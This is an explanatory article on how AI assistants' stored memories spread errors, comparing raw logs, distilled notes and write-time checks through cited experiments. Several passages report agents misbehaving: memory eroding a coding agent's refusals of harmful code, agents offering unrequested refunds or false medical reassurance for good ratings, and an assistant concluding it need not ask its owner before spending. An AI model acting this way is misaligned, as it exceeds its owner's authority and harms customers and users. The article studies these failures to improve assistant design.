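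A simpler precaution is to give each claim its own entry and record its source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes what supports a conclusion from what merely influenced it. The owner's remark is good evidence of what she thinks but almost no evidence of the wall's condition. The assistant could store "the owner thinks the surveyor is exaggerating" as one entry and "the surveyor found serious damp in the back wall" as another. It can then follow her opinion on the colour of the tiles and consider it when deciding how to raise the subject of the damp, but use the surveyor's finding to judge how urgent the repair is.

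## What happens when an assistant's own errors enter the record?

Separate entries can keep the owner's opinions apart from the surveyor's findings, but an assistant also writes down its own mistakes. In 2025, a developer connected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to the video game Pokémon Blue and let it play by itself. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants an item called TEA, which the original doesn't contain. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes how the model mixed up the two versions several times and spent many hours looking for the tea or trying to give it to the guard.

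That mix-up came from the model's training. The worst cases, which Google calls context poisoning, arose when false statements about the game got into the goals and the summary in the model's context window. These errors could take a very long time to undo, and meanwhile the model pursued impossible goals and repeated the same false statement. One plan was to walk into a house and out again in the hope that the guard would move.

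For a second run, the model had instructions to play like a newcomer and disregard what it remembered about the game. This seems to have prevented several mix-ups, though it may also have kept the model from using some useful knowledge. The instructions addressed the source of the errors, but they would not remove a false goal already in the summary.

### How one mistake becomes many entries

An error multiplies when the assistant reads a false entry, the entry shapes its answer, and the software stores that answer as a new entry. By week eight, the renovation record might contain three entries that agree only because they all come from one wrong sum: "Total budget: $70,000", "Premium kitchen fits the $70,000 budget" and "$70,000 budget leaves room for oak floors".

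Chen and colleagues studied a simple form of this loop. They invented facts, such as a figure of 68.91 million for a company called Baldrix Holdings, so that no model could know the answer from training. The false version differed by one digit. An append-only store began with ten entries about the figure, either one or nine of which were false. At each of 150 steps, the model read eight entries picked at random by the software and answered a plain question about the figure. The software then stored the answer as another entry. Nobody warned the model about errors or corrected its answers.

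The model contributes to this loop by tending to repeat what it reads. Chen and colleagues describe this tendency with a copy function, which gives the chance that the model states a falsehood when a certain fraction of the entries it has just read are false. They measured it by counting how often the model's answer was false at each fraction, for example across all the steps at which six of the eight entries were false. Because the software picks entries at random, the number of false ones the model reads can vary from step to step. Averaging the copy function over the possible selections gives the overall chance of a false answer, here called *p*.

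The false share, *f*, is the fraction of entries on the topic that are false. Its expected change at each step is

$$\text{expected change in } f = \frac{p - f}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of entries once the new answer is in the store. Suppose nine of ten entries are false and the model has a 70% chance of answering falsely. The store gains 0.7 of a false entry on average, so the expected false share is 9.7/11, or about 88%. The equation gives the same result, since (0.7 − 0.9)/11 is a drop of just under two percentage points from 90%.

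So a store should improve on average whenever the model is less likely than a randomly chosen entry to state the falsehood. The equation also shows why early answers change the false share more. In a store that is 90% false, a true answer lowers that share by eight points if it is the eleventh entry, but by about half a point if it is the 160th.

### Two outcomes with little in between

The main experiment used five open models with 8 to 27 billion weights and none of the remedies that Chen and colleagues tested separately, such as source labels or a supply of true entries. Each model did one run for each of 44 invented facts, making 220 runs, and each run began with a store in which nine out of ten entries were false. At the end, 39 stores were at most 31% false, with an average of 16%, and 173 were at least 51% false, with an average of 95%. Only eight runs (3.6%) ended in between, compared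 with the 20.6% expected from an even spread.

Chen and colleagues call a run captured if more than half the entries are false at the end. They followed two runs of one model, Gemma 3 27B, step by step, choosing the runs with its lowest and highest final false shares:

| Answer | Run that escaped: false entries read | Answer stored, and false share afterwards | Captured run: false entries read | Answer stored, and false share afterwards |
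|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7 of 8 | True, 82% | 7 of 8 | False, 91% |
| 2nd | 6 of 8 | True, 75% | 7 of 8 | False, 92% |
| 3rd | 7 of 8 | False, 77% | 8 of 8 | False, 92% |
| 4th | 6 of 8 | True, 71% | 7 of 8 | False, 93% |
| 21st | 4 of 8 | True, 32% | 8 of 8 | False, 97% |
| 150th | 2 of 8 | True, 7% | 8 of 8 | False, 99% |

The two runs concerned different invented facts, but both began with seven false entries and one true one in the context window. The model's first answer was right in one run and wrong in the other, and each answer made the next more likely to match it. The run with the right first answer stored the truth 148 times out of 150, and the other never did. In that second run, the share of false entries stopped just short of 100% because nothing can remove the one original true entry.

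The average doesn't show this split. The mean share of false entries at the end of the 220 runs was 79%, but only 18 runs ended within ten percentage points of that. In another set of 20 runs, Gemma started with one false entry in ten. The mean at the end was 46%, but no run finished between 31% and 51%. Ten runs had escaped and ten were captured. A developer who saw only the mean might picture many assistants with half-reliable records, when half would have mostly sound records and half mostly false ones.

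That result also shows that small errors can grow, because a store that started out 90% accurate ended up mostly false half the time. Gemma's capture rates were 70%, 75% and 68% with three, five and nine false entries at the start, but there were too few runs to rank rates this close together.

### Why a store can be expected to improve and still be captured

For four of the five models in the main experiment, the equation predicted improvement from the start. Yet at least 68% of every model's runs ended in capture. The worked example shows how both can be true. With a 70% chance of a false answer, the false share rises from 90% to 91% in seven runs out of ten and drops to 82% in the other three. The large drops outweigh the small rises, so the average false share falls even though most of the stores have become slightly worse.

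The next step starts from those different stores, so a run that has just gained a false entry is more likely to draw false entries again, while a run that has gained a true one is more likely to recover. Chen and colleagues tested whether the split depends on this feedback by replacing the model with a simulated coin that gave a false answer 30% of the time, regardless of the store's contents. With the coin, 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle range, where almost none of the models' runs had ended.

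The outcome is usually predictable early. In an initial batch of 15 runs, the direction of change by the second step matched the final result 12 times, and waiting until the thirtieth step did not improve the prediction. Chen and colleagues can't fully explain this. If the successive readings were independent, starting with eight times as many entries should have narrowed the spread of outcomes by a factor of 2.8, but it narrowed by a factor of only 1.07.

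The equation better predicts whether the share of false entries will grow or shrink when the store starts with few of them. If one of ten entries is false, a model that reads eight has an 80% chance of seeing it. When false entries are rare, the chance of seeing one is about eight times their share of the store. That share should therefore grow if the model repeats a lone falsehood more than one time in eight, and shrink if it does so less often.

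Chen and colleagues tested this threshold on the 36 real facts they had used to study prior knowledge, planting another real capital as the error. The threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs. A model that knows the subject copies less, so its false share is more likely to fall, but the threshold stays the same.

They generally measure copying in the same runs whose outcomes they then explain, which is easier than forecasting outcomes. They also tried forecasting with the invented facts. A copy function measured on half of the 44 facts predicted the capture rates on the other half to within about eight percentage points on average, but one measured on only three facts was off by 28 points. A developer using this method would first have to test a model on many topics.

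Starting with nine false entries out of ten, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was captured in all 20 of its runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20, or 85% together. Chen and colleagues had expected larger models to escape more often than not. They call these frontier models, though newer ones have since replaced both. Believing seven entries over one is also understandable when a model has no other information, and a person who found the same eight notes in a file would probably make the same choice.

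A badly contaminated store can still contain the truth. In a separate test with stores that were 90% false, Microsoft's Phi-4 answered correctly 23% of the time from a single random selection of entries. When it answered each question from eight separate selections, at least one answer was right for 75% of the facts. An assistant could therefore treat disagreement between its repeated answers as a sign that its entries conflict.

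### How far the result reaches

The work is a preprint, and Chen and colleagues plan to release their code and data only after a journal accepts it, so others can't yet check the results. They make no claim about how often assistants behave this way in actual use. The invented facts probably exaggerate the danger. Models that read only false entries repeated the falsehood every time when the fact was invented, but less often when it was real, even for the real facts they knew least well.

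In the experiment, the same question also comes up 150 times, and nobody looks at the answers. The owner would ask about her budget far less often, and she might notice a wrong figure. She might also say nothing about it for weeks, as she did with the original $70,000.

The split between two extremes depends on the store being append-only. Chen and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues on records whose entries can be replaced, where errors settle at a steady level instead. Most of the products described earlier let the assistant or the user edit entries in place, so they may behave more like the records Yang and colleagues studied.

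The most important simplification is that the software picks entries at random. Most assistants with large records search by similarity, and when Chen and colleagues tried this, the capture rates changed considerably:

| How the software picked eight entries | Captured, starting 10% false | Captured, starting 90% false |
|---|---|---|
| At random from entries on the topic | 53% | 93% |
| By similarity, from all entries | 3% | 100% |

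Similarity search made a mostly clean store much safer (a fall from 53% to 3%) and a mostly false one slightly worse (a rise from 93% to 100%). With only ten runs per model in each condition, the rise could be chance, but the fall is too large to be.

As with the two budget figures, similarity scores can't separate the true figure from one that differs by a digit. Two other ranking methods, based on matching words and short strings of letters, couldn't either, because the question doesn't contain the answer. Similarity search does return nearly the same entries each time. In one check, it picked the same eight entries at 59 consecutive steps, while random selection never repeated a set.

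Whether the fixed set is mostly true or mostly false, the few entries that differ from the majority have little chance to influence an answer. Chen and colleagues also tried fixing only some of the eight places and filling the rest at random. In mostly clean stores, the capture rate was 45% with no places fixed, 15% with four, 20% with six and zero with all eight.

This helps if the assistant's first entry about a fact was correct and does harm if it was wrong, as with the owner's budget. In an append-only record, her correction would be one true entry beside the original sum and everything the assistant wrote based on it, and the search might keep returning the older entries.

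### Mistakes in stored experience

Assistants that carry out longer tasks often store whole attempts, or lessons drawn from them, to use as examples later. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three such agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on internet-connected devices. Before each task, the software showed the agent how it had handled the most similar past tasks.

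All versions of an agent started with the same 100 or 180 examples. They differed in which of their own attempts they added:

| What the agent added to its record | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that matched the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

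Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, and the third hardly changed. The agents in the last row stored hundreds of new examples and improved, so the record's growth wasn't the problem. That row is a best case, because an assistant at work seldom has the right answers to compare with.

Another comparison links the decline to the errors themselves. Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved tasks but replaced its stored answers with the correct paths, and it immediately did better. When the agent stored every attempt, the gap between the two versions widened as the run continued. The agent was probably imitating its stored answers, because the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern.

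An agent can also store bad advice after a failure. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a travel task where the rules forbid customers to pay for changes with travel certificates. The payment fails, and the agent decides that it took the steps in the wrong order and stores a recommendation to reorder them and try again. The paper calls this the self-confirmation trap. Ding and colleagues point out that agents that learn from their own reflections typically store such lessons without separately testing whether they are true.

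A lesson drawn from a success can also cause later errors. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that learns to edit the first row after filtering a table. When a later table has a different order, the agent edits the wrong row. Because the original task succeeded, checking only for task success would not have kept this lesson out of the record.

### When experience weakens safe behaviour

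Stored experience can change an assistant's conduct as well as its answers. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of real software problems three times and draw strategies from its attempts. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context window. It refused 99.4% of the requests without them and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

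Shao and colleagues tested one agent, whose strategies were for solving ordinary programming problems. They compared a context containing the strategies with one containing no memory at all, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the strategies' advice from the effect of adding a large amount of text about getting code to work. Either way, the lower refusal rate is a concern for someone using the agent.

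They also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, often chose whatever had earned good feedback even when it harmed the customer or the business, though GPT-5 did so least often. A customer service agent whose history showed good ratings for refunds began to offer refunds that nobody had requested. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing, because reassurance had gone well before.

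Every entry in the refund history could be accurate, since the customers did get refunds and give good ratings. The mistake is in the lesson the agent draws from those entries, much as the renovation assistant might conclude from a run of quick approvals that it no longer has to ask. Checking each entry against what happened wouldn't reveal that mistake.

### What later work found

Newer studies support the finding that more experience can make an agent worse. *Hippo* (2026) reports that agents that kept adding experience without consolidating it could lose their early gains and end up performing worse than agents with no memory. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) tested web agents on 231 long tasks, giving them stored text that conflicted with the task at hand. The harm built up over many steps and did not appear in very short tasks. Moving the text from the system prompt to a place beside the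 web page made no difference, so presenting notes less like instructions may not protect an assistant from them.

But some stored lessons last. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested an agent on 185 tasks it had previously got wrong. The agent stored a lesson after repairing a mistake, and 76.9% of its repairs still worked the next time it met the same task, compared with 52.4% for an agent that simply tried again. By the third encounter, the figures were 67.3% and 42.9%. These were repeats of the same tasks, where a stored lesson should help most.

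In *MemGuard*, agents also did better when the software kept a quality score with each lesson and reused it later. So the same loop can preserve a good lesson or a bad one, and the form in which an agent stores its experience may affect which it keeps. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes errors that return through the rules an agent infers from its own earlier attempts.

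## Should the record hold what happened or what the assistant concluded?

Suppose the renovation assistant has asked the owner to approve three purchases above $1,000, and each time she agreed within minutes. Its record could hold a raw log of these events, which is an account of what people and software said and did, with no interpretation added. It could also hold a distilled note, which is a summary, rule or lesson that a model infers from the log:

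```
Raw log
Week 4   Asked the owner to approve tiles, $1,150. She approved after 4 minutes.
Week 6   Asked the owner to approve radiators, $1,300. She approved after 2 minutes.
Week 9   Asked the owner to approve scaffolding, $1,050. She approved after 9 minutes.
```

Distilled note
The owner is happy with purchases slightly above $1,000, so there is no need to ask.
```

Every line of the log is true, but the note goes further than the log supports, because three quick approvals don't give the assistant permission to stop asking. A reader needs the log as well as the note to see the gap.

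Logs have drawbacks too. If the owner and the assistant exchange 2,000 words a day, twelve weeks of log come to 168,000 words, most of them irrelevant to her next question. An accurate log also includes the assistant's mistakes, such as its statement in week two that she can spend $70,000, along with her own message that she has $60,000 in all.

### What a summary leaves out

Whoever writes a note has to decide what matters before knowing what will be asked later. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a summary that reduces a severe peanut allergy to "dietary preferences". When the user later asks whether a snack is safe, the assistant has no record of the allergy.

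They measured this loss on LoCoMo, a test with questions about long conversations. An assistant that read only summaries answered 75.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 87.3% for one that always went back to the raw log. For 15.4% of the questions, the summaries had lost evidence that the log still contained. On a second test, where facts changed over longer histories, Mem0, an existing summary-based system, lost the evidence for 29.6% of the questions.

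### The case for distilled notes

Notes do better when an assistant needs to learn how to do something. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that logs of past tasks are often too long and noisy to help directly with a new one. After each task, their system has a model judge whether the attempt succeeded and write a few lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. Before the next task, a similarity search loads the most relevant lessons.

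Ouyang and colleagues compared these notes with a system that stored raw logs and with an agent that had no memory. The tasks involved using websites, such as online shops and forums, or repairing software:

| Tasks and model | No memory | Raw logs | Distilled notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 48.8% |
| Websites, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| Websites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 46.3% |
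| Software, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 35.4% | 38.8% |
| Software, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 53.4% | 57.4% |

The table's comparison is slightly biased towards the notes, because the raw-log system kept only successful attempts while the notes also drew on failures. On the shopping tasks, Ouyang and colleagues compared the two systems using the same kinds of attempts. When both learned only from successes, the notes scored 46.5% and the raw logs 40.6%. When both also learned from failures, the gap widened, with scores of 49.7% and 41.7%. A failed attempt is probably more useful with an explanation of what went wrong, since an agent that sees only the log may imitate the mistake.

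The model that judged the attempts was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, so many lessons were based on wrong verdicts. These errors seem to have done little damage, because success rates were similar when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%. But the agent worked through a single stream of tasks, so a bad lesson had fairly little time to affect later ones.

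### One rewrite can erase months of notes

Notes also need maintenance, and the obvious method is to have a model rewrite the whole document whenever it learns something. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) followed a system that does this after every task in AppWorld, a test in which an agent operates simulated apps such as those for email and files.

| | Length of the notes | Accuracy |
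|---|---|---|
| No notes | – | 63.7% |
| After step 60 | 18,282 tokens | 66.7% |
| After step 61 | 122 tokens | 57.1% |

Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which a single rewrite removed more than 99% of the text in an agent's notes and left the agent worse off than if it had never taken any. They call this context collapse. It is one case study, but it shows that detail can disappear abruptly as well as gradually, as the owner's condition on the oak floor did.

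Their remedy, ACE, keeps each lesson as a separate item with its own identifier and two counters for how often the agent marked it as helpful or harmful. After a task, the model works out what there is to learn in one call and writes a few new items in another. Ordinary code then merges them into the document. The model never rewrites the whole text, so it can't drop a lesson about payments while shortening one about email.

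ACE reached 76.2% on AppWorld's standard tasks with these small edits and 67.3% without them. It raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score across standard and harder tasks from 42.4% to 59.4%, which is further evidence for keeping detailed notes.

The software still removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings. In the renovation record, that could merge the wrong budget entry with the corrected one. Small edits also preserve false notes just as they preserve true ones. On a task labelling financial documents, ACE lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3% when it had to learn during the test without seeing the correct answers.

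However, a few bad lessons may do little harm. In another experiment on the financial task, Zhang and colleagues deliberately added harmful lessons. Accuracy was 78.3% with none, 76.1% when they came at every fifth step, and 66.7% when they came at every step. Here the system could see the correct answers to its training questions, an advantage the owner's assistant would rarely have.

### How a deleted rule can come back

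In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues describe a problem that careful editing of notes may not solve. They call it error reproduction, and in the renovation it could happen like this:

1. In week ten, the assistant stores the rule that it doesn't need to ask about purchases slightly above $1,000.
2. In week twelve, it follows the rule and books a $1,400 delivery. The log shows that it booked the delivery without asking and that the goods arrived on time.
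3. The owner finds the rule and deletes it.
4. In week thirteen, the assistant looks through its log for lessons. It finds a booking that went smoothly without her approval and writes a new rule, "Book deliveries directly to save time."

Deleting the first rule doesn't change the log or any other rules the assistant has since inferred from it. Even if the assistant never sees the old rule again, it may still arrive at the same mistake from its past behaviour.

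The evidence that this happens in practice is limited. Wang and colleagues recorded which stored rules were in the context window during each task. They flagged a rule if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often. In most of the six settings, new rules were more likely to be flagged if they came from logs made under a flagged rule, by up to 55 points. But difficult tasks could cause both the old rule and the new one to be flagged, so Wang and colleagues treat the result as an association. They also had not checked the totals against the detailed logs.

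### Guidance that lasts for one task

Their proposed design, Anti-Persistence, keeps the logs and throws away the conclusions. For each new task, it works as follows:

1. **Look up similar tasks.** The software finds up to ten past tasks that resemble the new one in a list of outcomes. The list shows what kind of guidance the agent used each time and whether it succeeded.
2. **Choose a kind of guidance.** The agent can read the logs as they are, or a model can turn them into patterns of action from successes, a broader plan from successes, or warnings from failures.
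3. **Write the guidance.** The software retrieves up to five suitable logs, plus one success for contrast if it has chosen warnings. Unless the agent is to read the logs as they are, the model writes advice for this task only.
4. **Do the task.** The agent works with the logs or the advice in its context window.
5. **Keep the log and discard the advice.** The software stores what the agent did and whether it worked, then deletes the advice.

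In step 2, the software normally picks the option with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

r̄ is the option's average result on the similar tasks, weighted towards close matches and recent attempts. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, with a small deduction if the model had to write advice. N is the number of similar tasks, and n is the number that used this option. The second term favours options the agent has rarely tried.

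Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an invented task in which an agent must heat an egg and put it on the dining table. They give warnings a weighted success rate of 85% on similar tasks and deduct 0.20 for writing advice. With N = 10 and n = 2, the score for warnings is 0.85 − 0.20 + 0.54 = 1.19, the highest of the four. The model then reads three failed attempts. In one, the agent tried to heat a tomato without picking it up; in another, it put a potato on the table before heating it; and in the third, it searched the cupboards for a microwave that was in plain sight. The model writes a warning about each mistake. The agent then heats and delivers the egg in six steps, and the software deletes the warnings.

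In the renovation, the assistant's conclusion that it didn't need to ask would last for only one purchase. Before the next one, it would have to reread the log. It might then notice the owner's original instruction, but it could also draw the same wrong conclusion again.

### Where discarding helped and where it didn't

Wang and colleagues tested the design on household chores in a text game (ALFWorld), searches for products in a simulated shop (WebShop), and elementary science tasks (ScienceWorld). Each of three models went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. After each round, they froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. They repeated everything with three random seeds, which gave these average success rates after the last round:

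| Tasks and model | No memory | Logs | Stored rules | Logs and stored rules | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout | 29.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| WebShop, Llama-4-Scout | 33.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| ScienceWorld, Llama-4-Scout | 9.4% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.4% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.0% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
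| ScienceWorld, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 27.2% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-31B | 72.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| WebShop, Gemma-4-31B | 43.3% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| ScienceWorld, Gemma-4-31B | 44.2% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average | 40.6% | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

Anti-Persistence beat logs alone and stored rules alone in all nine settings. With Gemma on ScienceWorld, logs and stored rules combined beat it by 2.2 points, a small gap compared with the variation between runs. Reflexion, an older system in which an agent stores written reflections on its attempts, also did slightly better than Anti-Persistence with Gemma on ALFWorld (98.0% against 97.3%).

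The paper's title overstates these results. Agents with stored rules did better than agents with no memory in every setting. More worrying is that adding stored rules to the logs lowered success in seven of the nine settings. With Llama on ALFWorld, agents with both did worse than agents with either one alone.

Another comparison isolates the effect of keeping the advice, since both versions wrote advice for the current task but only one stored it for later. With Llama, success on ALFWorld was 54.7% when the software discarded the advice and 26.7% when the software kept it. With Qwen, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Discarding the advice also gave better results on WebShop, by 12.3 points with Llama and 6.7 with Qwen.

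Checking the advice first did not fully solve the problem. On WebShop, having GPT-5.5 screen new rules raised the success rate of an agent with stored rules from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding a fixed set of the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. These side experiments include no measure of uncertainty, and it isn't clear why the screened rules lowered success so much.

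The design can still reproduce errors, because temporary advice can lead to a bad action, which the log keeps and a model may later learn from. Wang and colleagues concede this, and also that discarding every conclusion means losing the benefit of reliable ones. An agent that has correctly worked out how to use a microwave has to work it out again. The design used about 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 for logs alone, but that count doesn't measure how much text each call has to process.

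These results are partly consistent with ReasoningBank, since in both studies agents did better when a model turned logs into advice than when they had only the logs. The studies differ on whether to keep the advice afterwards, but Ouyang and colleagues didn't test discarding it. They also used different models, tasks and methods of writing notes, so comparing the two studies can't show when stored advice starts to do harm.

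The case for discarding is strongest for the assistant's guesses about what its owner would allow. It doesn't apply to instructions she gave, such as the $1,000 rule.

### Notes that point back to the log

A record can also keep both and connect them. TierMem, built by Zhu and colleagues, stores the full history in read-only pages of about 1,000 tokens. It also keeps summaries, each linked to the pages that support it. For each question, the software retrieves the closest summaries, and a small model called a router decides whether they contain enough to answer it. If they don't, the assistant opens the linked pages first and searches the rest of the log only if those aren't enough. It can then save what it found as a new linked summary, although this feature was switched off in the main tests.

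On LoCoMo, the combined system answered 85.1% of questions correctly, close to the 87.3% for always reading the log. The average time per question fell from 17.2 to 6.8 seconds. Zhu and colleagues report 54.1% fewer input tokens, but that figure leaves out the router's own input. The reduction is about 46% when that input is included.

The links contributed to the accuracy. On questions that the router sent to the log, the assistant was right 81.7% of the time with links and 77.5% when it had to search the whole log by keyword. But a link may not lead the assistant to all the relevant evidence. Liu and Zhao (2026) found in *Memory Is a Derivation* that nearly 60% of the notes that looked unsupported by their own citations had support elsewhere in the history.

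The router is the weaker part. It sent 39% of all questions to the log, including only 71.7% of those that needed it. Because it decides from the summaries alone, it can easily miss a note that is precise but false. If the owner asks in week six whether she can afford the premium kitchen, the note "Total budget: $70,000" seems to contain everything the assistant needs. The note links to her message saying "$60,000 in all", but little in the note would prompt the router to open the link.

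## Can false entries be stopped before they are stored?

The best time to compare "$60,000 in all" with "Total budget: $70,000" is in week two, before the assistant has stored the note and based anything on it. A write-time check is a test that a proposed entry must pass before the software stores it. The result depends on what the check compares the entry with:

| The check compares the entry with | "Total budget: $70,000" in week two |
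|---|---|
| The history of what people said and did | Should fail, because the owner said "$60,000 in all" |
| The model's own verdict, repeated several times | Fails if most of the repeats notice the wrong sum |
| The entries already in the record | Passes, because nothing there contradicts it |
| The kind of source it came from | Looks doubtful, because the total is the assistant's own sum |

### Does the history support the entry?

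Liu and Zhao studied a procedure they call DerivAudit, which checks whether each entry follows from earlier conversations. For example, the entry "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" is supported only if the history shows that the user moved there, got the job, and moved because of it. If the user mentioned both events but never connected them, the entry is unsupported, even though most of it is true.

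One study collected 400 entries that two memory systems had written about long conversations, and had models judge each entry twice. In one round, the models saw only the passages that the entry cited. In the other, they also saw up to 12 passages that a word search had found in the earlier history. Older entries didn't count as independent evidence, so one stored mistake couldn't serve as proof of another.

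The citations were insufficient for 42.5% of the entries from one set of conversations and 51.0% from the other. The wider search supported nearly 60% of these, so a check that looks only at an entry's own citations would reject many sound entries. With the wider history, Liu and Zhao could label 391 of the 400 entries, 313 as supported and 78 as unsupported. Models assigned the labels, but human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample.

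Many of the failures were small changes of meaning. One man had said that he was learning the violin and had been playing the piano again for about four months, but in the entry he had been learning the violin for about four months. In another entry, a woman's hope of founding a sports academy became a project already under way.

Liu and Zhao then had three open models decide which of the 391 entries to admit. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of unsupported entries that the checker admitted, and the second is the share of supported entries that it kept:

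| Checker | Entry's own citations | Wider history | Wider history and a list of what must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 84.6% / 90.4% | 80.8% / 90.1% | 76.9% / 90.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.7% / 83.7% | 76.9% / 97.1% | 59.0% / 93.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% / 94.6% | 89.7% / 97.4% | 88.5% / 97.4% |

Even with the full list of conditions that had to hold, the checkers let through 59% to 89% of the unsupported entries. Without any check, 20% of the stored entries (78 of 391) would have been unsupported. At its best setting, Gemma would have stored about 46 unsupported entries and 294 supported ones, lowering that share to about 14%. With Llama, the share would have been about 18%. These gains are modest for a check that has to read a lot of history each time.

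### How true facts can hide a false connection

Gemma and Llama accepted more of the unsupported entries when given the wider history. This may be because a checker that searches the history can find separate passages that each make an entry look better supported. In the Boston example, it finds one passage about the move and another about the job, but neither includes the user's reason for moving.

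To test this, Liu and Zhao built 70 sets of matched examples, controlling where the evidence appeared. When the plausible facts were scattered across the history, Qwen caught only 8.6% of the false combinations by judging the whole entry, and 11.4% when it also had the list of conditions that must hold. Many true entries can only be confirmed by combining scattered passages, but scattered passages also make false combinations harder to reject. Liu and Zhao call this the distributed-evidence paradox.

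To test whether a long history alone confused the checker, the researchers replaced the plausible passages with irrelevant ones of the same length in the same positions. Qwen had accepted between 65% and 88% of the false entries, depending on the form of the check, and now accepted between 0% and 10%. It also rejected nearly all of them when the history contained an explicit correction. The checker would probably have caught the mistake if the user had said "I moved to be near my mother", but few people state the reasons that don't apply.

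Splitting an entry into separate facts doesn't solve this, because the false part may be the connection between them. On another set of constructed examples, Qwen detected 60.8% of the unsupported connections when it checked whole entries and 16.5% when it checked one fact at a time. Gemma and Llama detected none when they checked one fact at a time.

### How a stricter check can reject true entries

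A more thorough check can wrongly reject true entries. Suppose an entry makes five claims, all true, and a checker correctly accepts each claim 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it accepts all five about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), so it rejects almost a quarter of such entries.

Liu and Zhao measured a related effect by giving the checkers extra true statements to verify alongside a supported entry, without changing the entry itself. With four extra statements, acceptance fell from 99.4% to 98.1% for Qwen, from 97.4% to 35.5% for Llama, and from 93.3% to 2.6% for Gemma.

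Those figures may exaggerate the problem. The extra statements came from other entries about the same conversation, but the evidence shown to the checker didn't change. If that evidence didn't cover an extra statement, the checker had some reason to object. Still, the direction of the effect is plausible, and it matters most for long entries, which are also the most likely to contain an unsupported connection.

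An entry that passes the check can also become false when a model later rewrites it. In the same research, 15.8% of the entries Gemma wrote misstated whether something was planned, uncertain or done, and after four rounds of rewriting, 78.1% did. Different entries survived to each round, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. The increase is still a good reason to repeat the check whenever a model rewrites an entry, and to compare the new version with the history rather than with the previous version.

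### Asking the same model several times

*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proposes a simpler check. The software shows a model the proposed entry and its source, and asks it to rate from 0 to 1 how strongly the source supports the entry. It asks five times and stores the entry if the average rating is at least 0.7. For example, ratings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6 average 0.68, so the software would discard the entry.

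They argue that other admission rules don't test truth. If someone graduated in 2012, an entry giving 2015 is just as relevant, recent and new as the correct one, so a rule that scores only those qualities will treat the two alike.

They tested the check on equal numbers of true and false entries. With Qwen2.5-32B as the checker, the results were:

| Source of the entries | False share of what the software stored | True entries kept |
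|---|---|---|
| Short invented texts | 1.2% | 100% |
| Long conversations (LoCoMo) | 34.1% | 58% |
| Shorter conversations about people's lives (MSC) | 36.7% | 93% |

Zhang and Li acknowledge that the first result is close to a best case. The texts were short and unambiguous, and some of the false entries contained an obvious contradiction. The model was also checking material it had written itself.

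The conversation tests are more realistic but small. On LoCoMo, the percentages correspond to storing 29 of 50 true entries and 15 of 50 false ones. On MSC, they correspond to storing 38 of 41 true entries and 22 of 41 false ones, which is more than half of the false entries. Other models sometimes did better. Llama 3.3 70B lowered the false share on LoCoMo to 19.0% and kept 68% of the true entries.

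The check also had an advantage in the conversation tests, because Zhang and Li had already put the correct facts into the record it searched for support. A false entry therefore usually contradicted a correct one. In week two, the renovation record contains no correct budget to compare with the wrong one.

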